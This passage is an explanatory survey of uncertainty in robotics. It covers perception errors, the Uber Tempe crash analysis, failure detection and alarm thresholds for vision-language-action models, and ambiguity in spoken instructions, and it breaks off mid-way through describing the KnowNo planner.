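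Robots can misidentify unfamiliar objects even in a clear, well-lit view. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, trained a door detector on about 3,400 images. In a new building, it gave many false alarms because of visual structures that were not in the training images. Retraining would help in that building, but the problem would return in the next one.

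Finally, the scene may have changed since the robot last saw it. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot has to distinguish an object that has moved from one that is temporarily out of sight. It also has to allow for how likely different things are to move, since a day-old memory is good evidence of where a sofa is but not of where a cup is.

### Updating a belief about a person behind a door

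Suppose a home robot is about to push open a door with a frosted glass panel. At this time of day, there is a 2% chance that someone is standing behind it. The robot's person detector fires 90% of the time when someone is there and 5% of the time when no one is.

In 1,000 such approaches, someone is there 20 times, and the detector fires in 18 of them. It also fires in 49 of the 980 approaches where no one is there. Of the 67 detections, 18 are real, so a detection raises the probability of a person from 2% to about 27%. Most detections are false alarms, even though the detector is fairly good, because people are rarely there. In an office corridor where someone is behind the door 30% of the time, the same detection would raise the probability to 89%.

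Further readings are easier to combine using odds. Each detection multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds start at 20 to 980, rise to 360 to 980 after one detection, and reach 6,480 to 980 after a second independent one, a probability of about 87%. If the detector instead detects nothing on the second look, that result multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, and the probability falls to about 4%.

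The first detection also makes the robot less certain. Entropy rises from 0.14 bits at 2%, when the robot is nearly sure that no one is there, to 0.84 bits at 27%. A look can increase uncertainty without anything having gone wrong, and here the increase is a good reason to look again before pushing the door.

### Why two frames from one viewpoint are not independent

The 87% figure is correct only if the second reading can err independently of the first. Suppose a coat on a hook behind the glass has set off the detector. A tenth of a second later, the camera captures the same coat in the same light, and the detector fires again. In the extreme case, the second reading always matches the first, so it adds no information and the probability should stay at 27%.

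Velez and colleagues explain why it is a mistake to treat the detector's readings as independent. The readings would be independent if the robot knew the object and everything else that affects the image, including the lighting and the background, but it doesn't know all of that. If neither the robot nor the scene moves, successive images differ only by sensor noise, so the detector's outputs are strongly correlated.

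One of their corrections weights each new reading according to the robot's distance from its nearest earlier viewpoint. The weight is zero if the robot hasn't moved, and beyond a set distance the reading counts in full. If the robot at the door has moved half that distance, its new belief is about 57%, halfway between 27% and 87%.

The robot uses the same idea to choose where to look next. For each place the robot could stand, its planner estimates how much a reading from there would reduce the entropy. The expected reduction shrinks towards zero as readings from one spot accumulate, so the robot spreads out its viewpoints. The planner also weighs the length of the detour against the expected loss from accepting a false detection or rejecting a true one.

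Velez and colleagues compared their planner with one that assumed readings were independent, in simulated searches for text signs. The latter overvalued nearby readings and became overconfident. In a building with two signs and two decoys, it did significantly worse at telling signs from decoys. With one sign and one decoy, 24% of the objects their planner accepted were real signs, against 20% for the other, but this difference is well within the margin of error over 20 trials.

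Some errors remain correlated even when the robot moves. If the training data contained no coats on hooks, the detector may mistake the coat for a person from every angle. A correction based on distance would then give several wrong readings full weight.

### How neural networks estimate their own uncertainty

The door example used fixed error rates, which engineers can measure on labelled images. A neural network also gives a confidence for each new image, but this raw number is often poorly calibrated. Engineers commonly use four methods to try to get a better estimate.

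An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much the answers of several separately trained networks differ. Running five networks takes roughly five times the computation, which is a burden on a robot's onboard hardware. The networks also usually share training data. If that data included many white cups and no hearing-aid cases, all five may confidently call the case behind the cereal box a cup.

Dropout gets a similar spread of answers from one network. During training, the software switches off a random set of the network's units at each step. If it keeps doing this while the robot is operating, twenty passes over the same image give twenty slightly different answers. The robot stores only one network but still has to run it many times. The spread also depends on the fraction of units switched off, which a designer chose, and because all the variants come from the same network, they may share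 its mistakes.

With learned variance, the network outputs an estimate and a figure for how far off that estimate may be. Suppose it estimates the distance to a person as μ, with standard deviation σ, and the true distance is *y*. Training can use a penalty that Senanayake lists as a measure of prediction quality:

$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the estimate is 2 metres off, a predicted σ of 0.5 metres gives a penalty of 8.2, while a σ of 2 metres gives 2.1. If the estimate is only 0.1 metres off, the same two values of σ give penalties of 0.2 and 1.6. The network therefore minimises its penalty by predicting a large σ where its errors tend to be large, for example in glare or at long range. But σ is itself a prediction learned from the training images, so the network may get both the distance and σ wrong on an unfamiliar object.

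A fourth method measures distance from the training data. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the robot checks how far the new image's features are from those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single feature is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, to account for how much the feature normally varies. This method can flag an object that every member of an ensemble gets wrong, but only if the object's features differ from those of the training images. If the network has learned to use only whiteness and a curved edge, a hearing-aid case can have features close to those of the cups. A cup in a new colour may have features far from those of the training images even though the network identifies it correctly.

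None of these methods represents what the camera could not see at all. If a person is completely hidden behind a parked van, the detector produces no detection and therefore no confidence score. The robot also needs a belief about hidden places, as the rover does.

### Separate scores for seeing and planning

The vision-language model in Bhatt and colleagues' driving experiments has one part that turns images into features and another that writes plans. Their method scores the two separately, so a low score shows which one needs work. They illustrate the difference with two street scenes. In one, shadow and occlusion make the objects hard to identify. In the other, the objects are clear but the instruction mentions a traffic light that isn't there.

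The perception score works as follows:

1. Engineers collect labelled images, here 542 from a driving simulator, containing about 3,000 objects such as cars, stop signs and pedestrians.
2. For each object, they record one minus the network's confidence in the correct class. This is the basic score used in conformal prediction.
3. For a new image, they take the confidence of the second most likely class and subtract it from one. That gives the cut-off at which only the most likely class survives.
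4. The perception score is the share of the recorded scores that fall below this cut-off.

If the network gives 0.6 to "pedestrian", 0.3 to "bicycle" and 0.1 to "sign", the cut-off is 0.7. If 88% of the recorded scores are below 0.7, the perception score is 0.88. Bhatt and colleagues call it an "uncertainty score", although a higher value means more certainty.

They present the score as a lower bound on the probability that the network is right, but that claim is too strong. Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate for a cut-off chosen in advance, whereas here the cut-off depends on each new image. Suppose half of all images are easy, and the network always classifies them correctly with 0.9 confidence. The other half are hard, and on these it gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three classes and is right a third of the time. A hard image would then score about 0.67, because the easy images in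 the calibration set raise the score.

The decision score concerns whether the written plan obeys driving rules. Bhatt and colleagues wrote ten such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, next or eventually. One rule requires the car to wait whenever there is a pedestrian. A program turns each plan into a sequence of states, and a model checker, software that tests such sequences against logical rules, determines whether the plan complies. Checking every plan on the road could take too long, so they checked plans for 400 simulated images in advance. They also asked the model whether each plan obeyed the rules and recorded its confidence in "yes". On the road, the system converts that confidence into a decision score by comparing it with the recorded cases, and carries out the plan only if the score is at least 0.7.

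The first intervention has the robot look again when the perception score is below 0.7. The robot rotates its camera, switches to another one, or waits briefly and takes a new picture, and repeats this until the score is high enough. In 50 real driving scenes, this raised the average perception score from 0.84 to 0.94. The average decision score rose only from 0.28 to 0.31, so poor pictures were not the main reason for the model's bad plans.

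A higher threshold requires more looks but makes the plans more likely to obey the rules. In simulation, a threshold of 0.5 for both scores led to about 0.3 extra looks on average, and the plans obeyed the rules with a probability of 86%. At 0.7 the figures were 1.2 looks and 96%, and at 0.9 they were 3.6 looks and 98%. However, if a network's confidence fluctuates, repeating until the score passes may accept one picture by luck and discard the doubtful ones. A Bayesian update would use all the pictures, giving less weight to those taken from the same spot.

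The second intervention is fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. The system skips images with low perception scores, has the model write plans for the rest, and keeps only plans that pass all ten rules. The paper's main results are up to 40% less variability and up to 5% more success, compared with a model fine-tuned on plans that passed the same rules but without the image filter.

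| Model, all with repeated looking | Average probability of obeying the rules | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.316 | 0.180 |
| Fine-tuned without the image filter | 0.933 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned with the image filter | 0.959 | 0.025 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on plans that obey the rules. Filtering out doubtful images increases success a little further and makes the results steadier, which is modest support for scoring perception separately. All four rule-breaking plans in the 50 scenes had decision scores below 0.7, so the system would not have carried them out, but four failures are too few to show how reliable the score is.

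The method also assumes that real scenes resemble the simulated ones used for calibration. Bhatt and colleagues checked this by comparing the network's confidence scores for correct predictions in the two settings, and found them similar. These scores could be similar even if the network were wrong more often in one setting than in the other.

### Passing perceptual doubt on to the planner

Rejecting doubtful images helps little when every available view is doubtful. Several papers from 2026 instead pass the uncertainty on to the planner. *Reliability-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Sobczak, Kelesoglu and Domańska, 2026) gives a language model a list of detected objects with a confidence for each detection, the reliability of attributes such as colour, and the uncertainty of each position. The model chooses among the objects using a score built from these figures. When uncertainty was medium or high,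 its decisions were substantially more robust than those of a language model that ignored reliability, and overconfidence led to less unsafe behaviour. The experimenters controlled the level of uncertainty in each test, so it is unclear how well the approach works when the reliability figures are wrong.

In *D-World* (2026), a language-model planner writes possible movements, tries them in a simulated copy of the scene and chooses one, taking into account the uncertainties that the perception module reports. It can also test a movement in several versions of the scene. If the results agree, the movement probably tolerates errors in the robot's estimate of the scene. If they disagree, the robot can first touch or move something to learn more about the scene. The planner also outputs a confidence estimate for the movement's success, but a low value does not stop the robot from acting.

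*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) uses a symbolic planner, which works with facts and formal rules rather than sentences. In its example, a robot putting away groceries queries a vision-language model about whether each shelf is clear and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of accepting the likelier answer. Suppose the top shelf is clear with probability 0.60 and the bottom shelf with probability 0.95. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.57 that both shelves are clear and 0.38 that only the bottom one is. These two states account for 95% of the probability, and putting the milk on the bottom shelf works in both. A planner given only the most likely state might choose the top shelf, and the robot might knock over a jar.

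The method first removes impossible states, such as a carton being in two places at once. It then looks for a plan that works in as many of the most likely remaining states as possible. Compared with planning from the single most likely state, this raised the success rate from 16.7% to 32.6% in a world of stacked blocks and from 70.7% to 80.0% in a grocery task. The gain in the block world is large, but about two-thirds of the plans there still failed. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that errors about different facts are independent, but a shadow across both shelves would make those errors related.

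This method has no step for choosing where to look next, and *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* likewise leaves that step to future work. But keeping several possible states can be combined with looking again. In simulated homes with hidden objects, Azran and Keren's method outperformed single-state planning by 20.9 percentage points before an extra look and by 16.5 points after one.

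### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, found that the probable cause was the inattention of the car's human operator, who was looking at a phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. The car's recorded data also show how perceptual uncertainty can lead to a bad decision even when the sensors have detected something.

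| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
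| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Declares an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. A single position does not show which way something is moving, and after every change but the last the software predicted that she would stay still. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software combined that history with a typical goal for the class, predicting that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before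 impact, the software assigned the supposed bicycle a goal without any history and placed it fully in the car's path.

By then, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than the software allowed. Uber had designed the system to hold back braking for one second in such emergencies, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

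Better probabilities alone would probably not have prevented this. If the classifier had given perfectly calibrated probabilities for vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian and unknown object, but the rest of the software had still used only the most likely class, it would have discarded her earlier positions each time that class changed. A system that carried its estimates from one moment to the next could have kept tracking one object moving steadily to the right while its class remained uncertain, and her path mattered more than her class for avoiding a collision.

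The system's designers also had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, although the software could sometimes predict such a crossing from the speed of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. In Bayesian terms, a possibility with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Uber's training for operators covered jaywalking, so the omission did not come from a lack of data.

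Better probabilities would not have changed the braking rule either. The software placed the object in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact and still did not brake. During its tests, Uber had switched off the car's built-in automatic emergency braking. When Volvo, which made the car, simulated the crash with that system on, the car began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This suggests that braking mattered a lot, but the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they don't show that perception was unimportant.

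In Uber's own simulation, revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The software also kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and accounted for the possibility of jaywalking, so the result can't be credited to better classification alone.

Better perception could still have helped indirectly, by reducing false alarms and therefore the need for the one-second delay. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause sudden, unnecessary braking. After the crash the company removed the delay and, according to the NTSB, reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph.

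## Competence uncertainty: whether the robot's own skill will work

Competence uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the robot's own learned skill will succeed in a given case. A robot can see a wet plate clearly and know that it belongs in the sink, but still drop it on the way. This uncertainty arises because VLA models learn their movements from recorded demonstrations, and the plate may be wetter, heavier or further away than any in the recordings. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in these models, puts their success rates at up to 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones.

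*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes two such failures in simulation. In the first, the experimenters had moved a plate, and the robot picked up a bowl correctly but set it down where the plate had stood during training. In the second, the robot opened a drawer correctly but could not grasp a bowl whose appearance had changed. A clearer instruction would probably not have helped in either case.

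### Is it only epistemic uncertainty?

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's epistemic uncertainty as how poorly its training data support a situation. A robot that has never handled a wet plate has this kind of uncertainty about the task, and demonstrations with wet plates should reduce it.

However, robots also fail at familiar tasks. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, put two moka pots on a stove in only 22% of simulated attempts, although the task is a standard benchmark with demonstrations to learn from. After enough attempts, the robot's developers would know its success rate precisely but still not know whether the next attempt would work. Robots can also succeed in unfamiliar conditions. In one group of tasks in Lee and Har's benchmark, the robot still succeeded in 97.8% of attempts when the colour,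 texture or size of objects was changed.

Competence uncertainty is better understood as doubt about an outcome, with both epistemic and aleatoric causes. The robot may lack training, or a wet plate may slip by chance from a good grip. This doubt deserves its own name mainly because it has its own remedies, such as practice, a different grip or having a person carry the plate.

### Why it is hard to measure

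Some VLA models assign probabilities to possible movements. OpenVLA divides each of seven movement dimensions, such as height or gripper opening, into 256 bins and gives every bin a probability at each step. Many newer models output continuous movements without probabilities.

Any probabilities the robot produces measure its uncertainty about the next movement rather than the outcome. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that learned from people who opened and closed the gripper at random while moving it empty. The robot will be very unsure whether to open or close its empty gripper, but this makes no difference to the task.

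*SAFE* tested four scores based on such probabilities by measuring their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On tasks that the detectors had not seen, the four scores had average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62.

Errors also build up over time. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) contrasts a planner, which may make a single wrong choice, with a VLA model, whose movements may gradually drift off course. A gripper that starts slightly off course may miss the plate several seconds later. Often it is clear only at the end whether an attempt worked, so it is hard to tell which earlier steps were mistakes.

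Ensembles need a lot of computation, especially with models as large as these. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) avoided training several large models from scratch by fine-tuning one model more than once, with the data in a different order each time. Each decision still took about 1.5 times as long with two copies and about 2.5 times as long with four.

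A developer who has the finished model but not its training data can't measure how far a scene is from that data. With some commercial models, outsiders can't read the internal activations either, which rules out methods that depend on them.

### What averaging hides

A simple way to score a whole attempt is to average the model's entropy over all its steps. But a failed attempt may go smoothly for most of its length and go wrong in a few seconds, which barely affect the average. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Averaging Trap".

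Suppose a robot tries twice to carry a plate to the sink. Each attempt lasts 300 steps, or 15 seconds at 20 steps per second. In the first, entropy is 0.5 for 240 steps and 2.0 for the 60 steps in which the plate slips and falls. In the second, entropy is 0.9 except for one harmless step at 4.0, and the plate reaches the sink.

| Score for the attempt | Plate falls | Plate reaches the sink |
|---|---|---|
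| Average over all 300 steps | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Highest single step | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Highest average over any 60 steps in a row | 2.00 | 0.95 |

The overall average makes the successful attempt look riskier, and so does the highest single step. Only the last score, the maximum over a sliding window, ranks the two correctly. If $e_k$ is the entropy at step *k* and *w* is the length of the window, this score is

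$$S = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1} e_k$$

The window is short enough for three bad seconds to fill it and long enough to dilute a single odd step.

Tang and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. On LIBERO-10, its set of ten long tasks, the plain average had an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Using a 70-step window raised it to 0.699. Single-step maximums did worse than the average because successful attempts also contain brief spikes. On another set of tasks, though, the plain average reached 0.845.

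A maximum also tends to be higher in longer attempts, and failed attempts in LIBERO run until a time limit while successful ones stop early. This may explain some of the window's advantage, but not all of it, because a single-step maximum would benefit in the same way. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing attempts at a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

The full method of Tang and colleagues also weights the seven movement dimensions and the moments when a movement reverses direction, and it reached 0.838 on LIBERO-10. They argue that these reversals are a strong sign of failure, but when they tuned all the weights together, the best settings for two of the four task sets gave reversals very little weight. Weights tuned on a different task set scored only 0.715 on LIBERO-10, so most of the gain beyond the window seems to depend on tuning for the specific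 tasks.

The window also delays the alarm. In the example, the window average would reach the alarm threshold of 1.4 36 steps (1.8 seconds) after the plate began to slip, and the plate may have hit the floor by then.

### Sampling, disagreement and perturbation

Several methods estimate uncertainty by measuring how much the proposed movement varies when something that should make little difference changes. They don't use the model's own probabilities.

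The simplest thing to change is the random noise from which many models generate a movement. The robot generates perhaps ten movements for the same scene and measures their spread. *SAFE* found that generating ten movements instead of one took 1.5 times as long with π0, a widely used VLA model, and 2.2 times as long with a related model. Spread can also mislead. If there are two good ways around a mug, the movements will differ even though both would work. A robot that has memorised the old position of a plate may generate ten similar movements towards the wrong place. On one set of tasks in Lee and Har's benchmark, in which the objects had been moved, sampling had an AUROC of 0.484, where 0.5 is chance level.

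Römer and colleagues compare copies of the model instead. Their method applies to flow-based models, which start from random noise and turn it into a movement in small steps. At each step, the model computes a velocity, meaning the direction and speed in which to change the unfinished movement. The method sums the differences between two copies' velocities:

$$D = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\rVert^2\,ds$$

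Here *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), $x_s$ is the unfinished movement, $u^1$ and $u^2$ are the two velocities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over unfinished movements generated by the first copy. The weight *s*/(1 − *s*) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at *s* = 0.9, so disagreement counts most when the movement is nearly complete. Römer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, *D* equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

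This score raised no alarm in 81% of successful attempts, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar scenes. It also helped Römer and colleagues decide which new demonstrations to collect for a real robot arm. After 150 demonstrations, average success was 47%, 8 to 25 percentage points higher than with other ways of choosing them. This result supports the view that part of competence uncertainty is epistemic.

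Lee and Har's method needs only one trained model. It makes four copies, adds small random changes to some of their weights, and gives all the copies the same starting noise. If training has firmly settled what to do in a scene, the copies should still propose similar movements. On a real arm, AUROC fell from 0.75 with the best size of change to 0.40 when the changes were three times as large. Lee and Har call the method "training-free", but they used 20 successful and 10 failed attempts to choose the size of the changes.

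Keller and colleagues instead measure distance from the training data, using the VLA model's internal features. Their score approaches 1 as a scene gets further from all the training demonstrations. It performed about as well as a two-model ensemble on LIBERO-10 and was up to about 50 times faster to compute. They caution that this benchmark mostly tests whether a score can tell well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. It is a weaker test of whether a score can identify the risky attempts within one task, because chance strongly affects which attempts succeed.

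### Probes inside the model

A probe is a small network that reads a larger model's internal activations. *SAFE* rests on the observation that when a VLA model is failing, its activations move into a similar region whatever the task. Training the probe takes three steps:

1. Run the robot on several tasks and record the VLA model's activations at each step.
2. Label each attempt as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong.
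3. Train the probe to give high scores throughout failed attempts and low scores throughout successful ones.

A probe of this type takes less than a millisecond per step, but its training labels are crude. A failed attempt may begin with ten seconds of good movement, and the probe learns to score those seconds as failure too. It also learns from what happens after the failure, for example once a plate has hit the floor, when a warning is no longer useful.

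In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore train their probe, VLA-TuG, only on the part of a failed attempt before the failure. They tested it on 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. On most tasks outside its training, it gave more early warnings than the probes in *SAFE*, and its advantage was largest when the robot needed a skill that the probe had never seen. The method requires extra labels marking the moment of failure, which a language model produced for about one cent per failed attempt. Mistakes in those labels would change which warnings count as early.

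Both probes must be trained on failed attempts, which can be dangerous or expensive to collect on a real robot. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) avoids this by training only on successful demonstrations. Its probes estimate how far the task has advanced, and its monitor raises an alarm when progress becomes abnormal. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses two scores, and only their combination was reliable across tasks. One score works best when an unfamiliar scene makes the robot move jerkily. The other is better when the robot keeps retrying the same action or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene.

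### Confidence trained on outcomes

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues estimate, at every step, the probability that the attempt will succeed. They train the estimate at each step to match the estimate at the next step, and only the last estimate is trained directly on the outcome. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. If attempts with a firm grip on the plate usually succeed, training will raise the estimate just before a firm grip, even in an attempt that later fails because the robot bumps into a chair.

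The method can use a model's action probabilities without reading its activations. Used this way with OpenVLA on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.73, against about 0.70 for the better of the two probes from *SAFE*. The probabilities therefore carry information about success that simple averages and maximums don't capture. Karli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training a small network on the sequence of uncertainty values within each step.

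*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) changes the VLA model so that its confidence in its movements is higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. In simulation, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.74, but the robot's success rate fell from 58% to 55%, a drop small enough to be chance. A simple probe that left the robot's behaviour unchanged reached an AUROC of 0.64, and Godwin's data could not establish that CalVLA was better than the probe.

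### From a score to an alarm

To set the alarm threshold, Lee and Har collect 50 successful attempts in familiar conditions and record the highest score in each. They use conformal prediction with a 5% error rate, which sets the threshold at the second-highest of the 50 scores. A new attempt that succeeds in the same familiar conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. *SAFE* varies its threshold over the course of an attempt, while Lee and Har keep theirs constant because a changed scene can make the robot work faster or slower.

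This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it and miss every failure. Lowering the threshold catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but also interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded.

Karli and colleagues' help triggers, signals that the robot should ask a person for help, illustrate the trade-off. They ran a robot arm in a toy kitchen and trained two versions of their classifier. One learned from data in which an expert had marked every step where the robot needed help, while the other learned only from whether each attempt succeeded.

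| | Trained on marked steps | Trained on outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Average step of first trigger in a failed attempt | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Share of steps with a trigger in failed attempts | 47% | 11% |
| Triggers per successful attempt | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The first version asks earlier but interrupts successful attempts about six times as often. A household might prefer the first for carrying a pan of hot oil and the second for folding towels. In familiar conditions, the version trained on marked steps caught 78% of the steps where the robot needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. A conformal threshold on entropy caught 82%, but only 32% of its requests were justified. Karli and colleagues set that threshold to limit missed requests, so frequent requests were to be expected.

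Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold that limits both false alarms and missed or late warnings. If the calibration data can't support both limits, the method gives no threshold, which is useful to know before putting a robot to work. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the limits.

Limits on both error rates also make it possible to estimate how often an alarm is correct, using the same arithmetic as in the example of the person behind the door. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 100 attempts, and its detector catches 60% of failures and gives false alarms in 15% of successes. It will raise 12 true alarms and 12 false ones. If the robot improves and fails in only 5 of 100 attempts, the same detector will raise 3 true alarms and about 14 false ones. As the robot becomes more reliable, a larger share of its alarms are false, so people may well start to ignore them.

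### Unseen tasks and real robots

Most of these detectors beat their baselines on average, but usually modestly. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't.

| Work | Simulator or robot | Tasks | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | LIBERO-10 and SimplerEnv simulators | 10 and 8, some withheld from training | Distance from stored features of earlier attempts | AUROC 0.78 against 0.74 on withheld tasks |
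| Römer and colleagues | Two simulators and a real FR3 arm | 3 on the real arm | Detector of unfamiliar scenes | Balanced accuracy 72% against 64% |
| Lee and Har | LIBERO-PRO simulator | 12 sets of 10, with changed scenes | Spread of sampled movements | AUROC 0.87 against 0.81 |
| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | Real Franka arm | 13, some withheld from training | The same network, trained as in *SAFE* | AUROC 0.68 against 0.57 on withheld tasks |
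| *Progress Probes $P^2$* | VLABench simulator and a real robot | 6 and 6 | *SAFE* and another monitor | AUROC 0.79 and 0.78, equal to or above the baselines |

The drop in score on unseen tasks varies widely. In simulation, the simpler of *SAFE*'s two probes averaged 0.81 on tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on withheld ones. In Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' tests with real robots, the same probe's score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 on one arm and from 0.79 to 0.64 on the Franka.

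The predicted probabilities were even worse on the Franka. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. Half the attempts in the Franka data succeeded, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. *SAFE*'s other probe did worse than that on withheld tasks, scoring 0.288. Temporal-difference training lowered its score to 0.215.

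The best method can also vary with the setting. In Lee and Har's real-robot test, an arm trained with a green cup had to put a black one in a box. A detector of unfamiliar scenes reached an AUROC of 0.95, while their own method reached 0.86. In simulation, the same type of detector had scored between 0.54 and 0.97. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar features may predict failure better when a robot has only one task in a fairly fixed setting. A home robot has many tasks, and many unfamiliar things in a home are harmless.

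Thresholds also become less reliable when the task changes. On unseen simulated tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit in 40–86% of the runs for which Podolinsky and colleagues' method gave a threshold, compared with at most 21% of runs for ordinary conformal thresholds. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because its figure leaves out the runs it could not certify.

Early warning of failure on a real robot remains weak. Podolinsky and colleagues score detectors by the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of attempts would score 20%. VLA-TuG scored 48% on real tasks from its training but 26% on tasks it had not seen, and the better of *SAFE*'s probes scored 25%. If a household gave its robot a new chore, such an alarm would be only slightly better than chance at warning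 of a failure in time.

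## Semantic uncertainty: what the instruction means

People often leave out context that a robot would need. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, 50 people wrote 500 questions they might ask a robot in a home, and 32.4% of the questions lacked such context.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

An instruction can leave its meaning open in three ways, and each needs a different sort of answer.

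"Put the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there are two bowls, and the person can settle it by specifying "the plastic bowl".

"Clean the table thoroughly" is vague, so the person has to set a standard, such as "until it stops feeling sticky".

"Set the table for my guests" is missing information if nobody has told the robot how many guests are coming. The words have only one meaning, but the person has to supply a fact, such as "there will be six of us".

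Some phrases are harder to classify as vague or ambiguous. In a simulated experiment by Ren and colleagues, a robot had to move "a few blocks" on a table that held three. Their program used "a few", "some", "a handful of" and even "a couple of" to mean either two or three. "A few" is vague because no exact number separates a few from many. But with only three blocks on the table, just two readings are plausible, and a person can choose between them as if the phrase were ambiguous. If the robot had a box of forty blocks, listing every possible number would be useless, and the robot should instead ask what the blocks are for. The person may also not care about the exact number, in which case the robot doesn't need to ask.

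Sun and colleagues classify "the small box" as ambiguous, although "small" is a vague word. Suppose a room has boxes 10, 12 and 60 centimetres wide. Two are clearly small, so the phrase is ambiguous, and the person can point to the one they mean. If the widths are 10, 30 and 60 centimetres, the middle box is a borderline case. But "the" implies that the person has one box in mind, so the robot can reasonably bring the smallest, and the vagueness of "small" does no harm. The three definitions therefore work better for an instruction in a particular scene than for a phrase on its own.

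Researchers also use "vague" in other ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *REI-Bench* (2025) applies it to expressions whose meaning depends on earlier conversation, such as "it". *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to instructions that were shortened but remained clear, such as "heat the bread" in place of "heat up the bread with the microwave". Human annotators had to agree unanimously that each short version kept the original meaning. The short versions still lowered task success by about 20% in relative terms, averaged over six agents that included GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The agents also produced an empty plan 54% more often. Since people found these instructions clear, a robot that asked about them would mostly be a nuisance.

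### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Many later methods build on KnowNo, the planner that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives a written description of the scene, the person's instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave".
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
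3. The program asks the model which option is correct and requires a single letter from A to E. The model's probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidence in the options.
4. Conformal prediction decides which options to keep.
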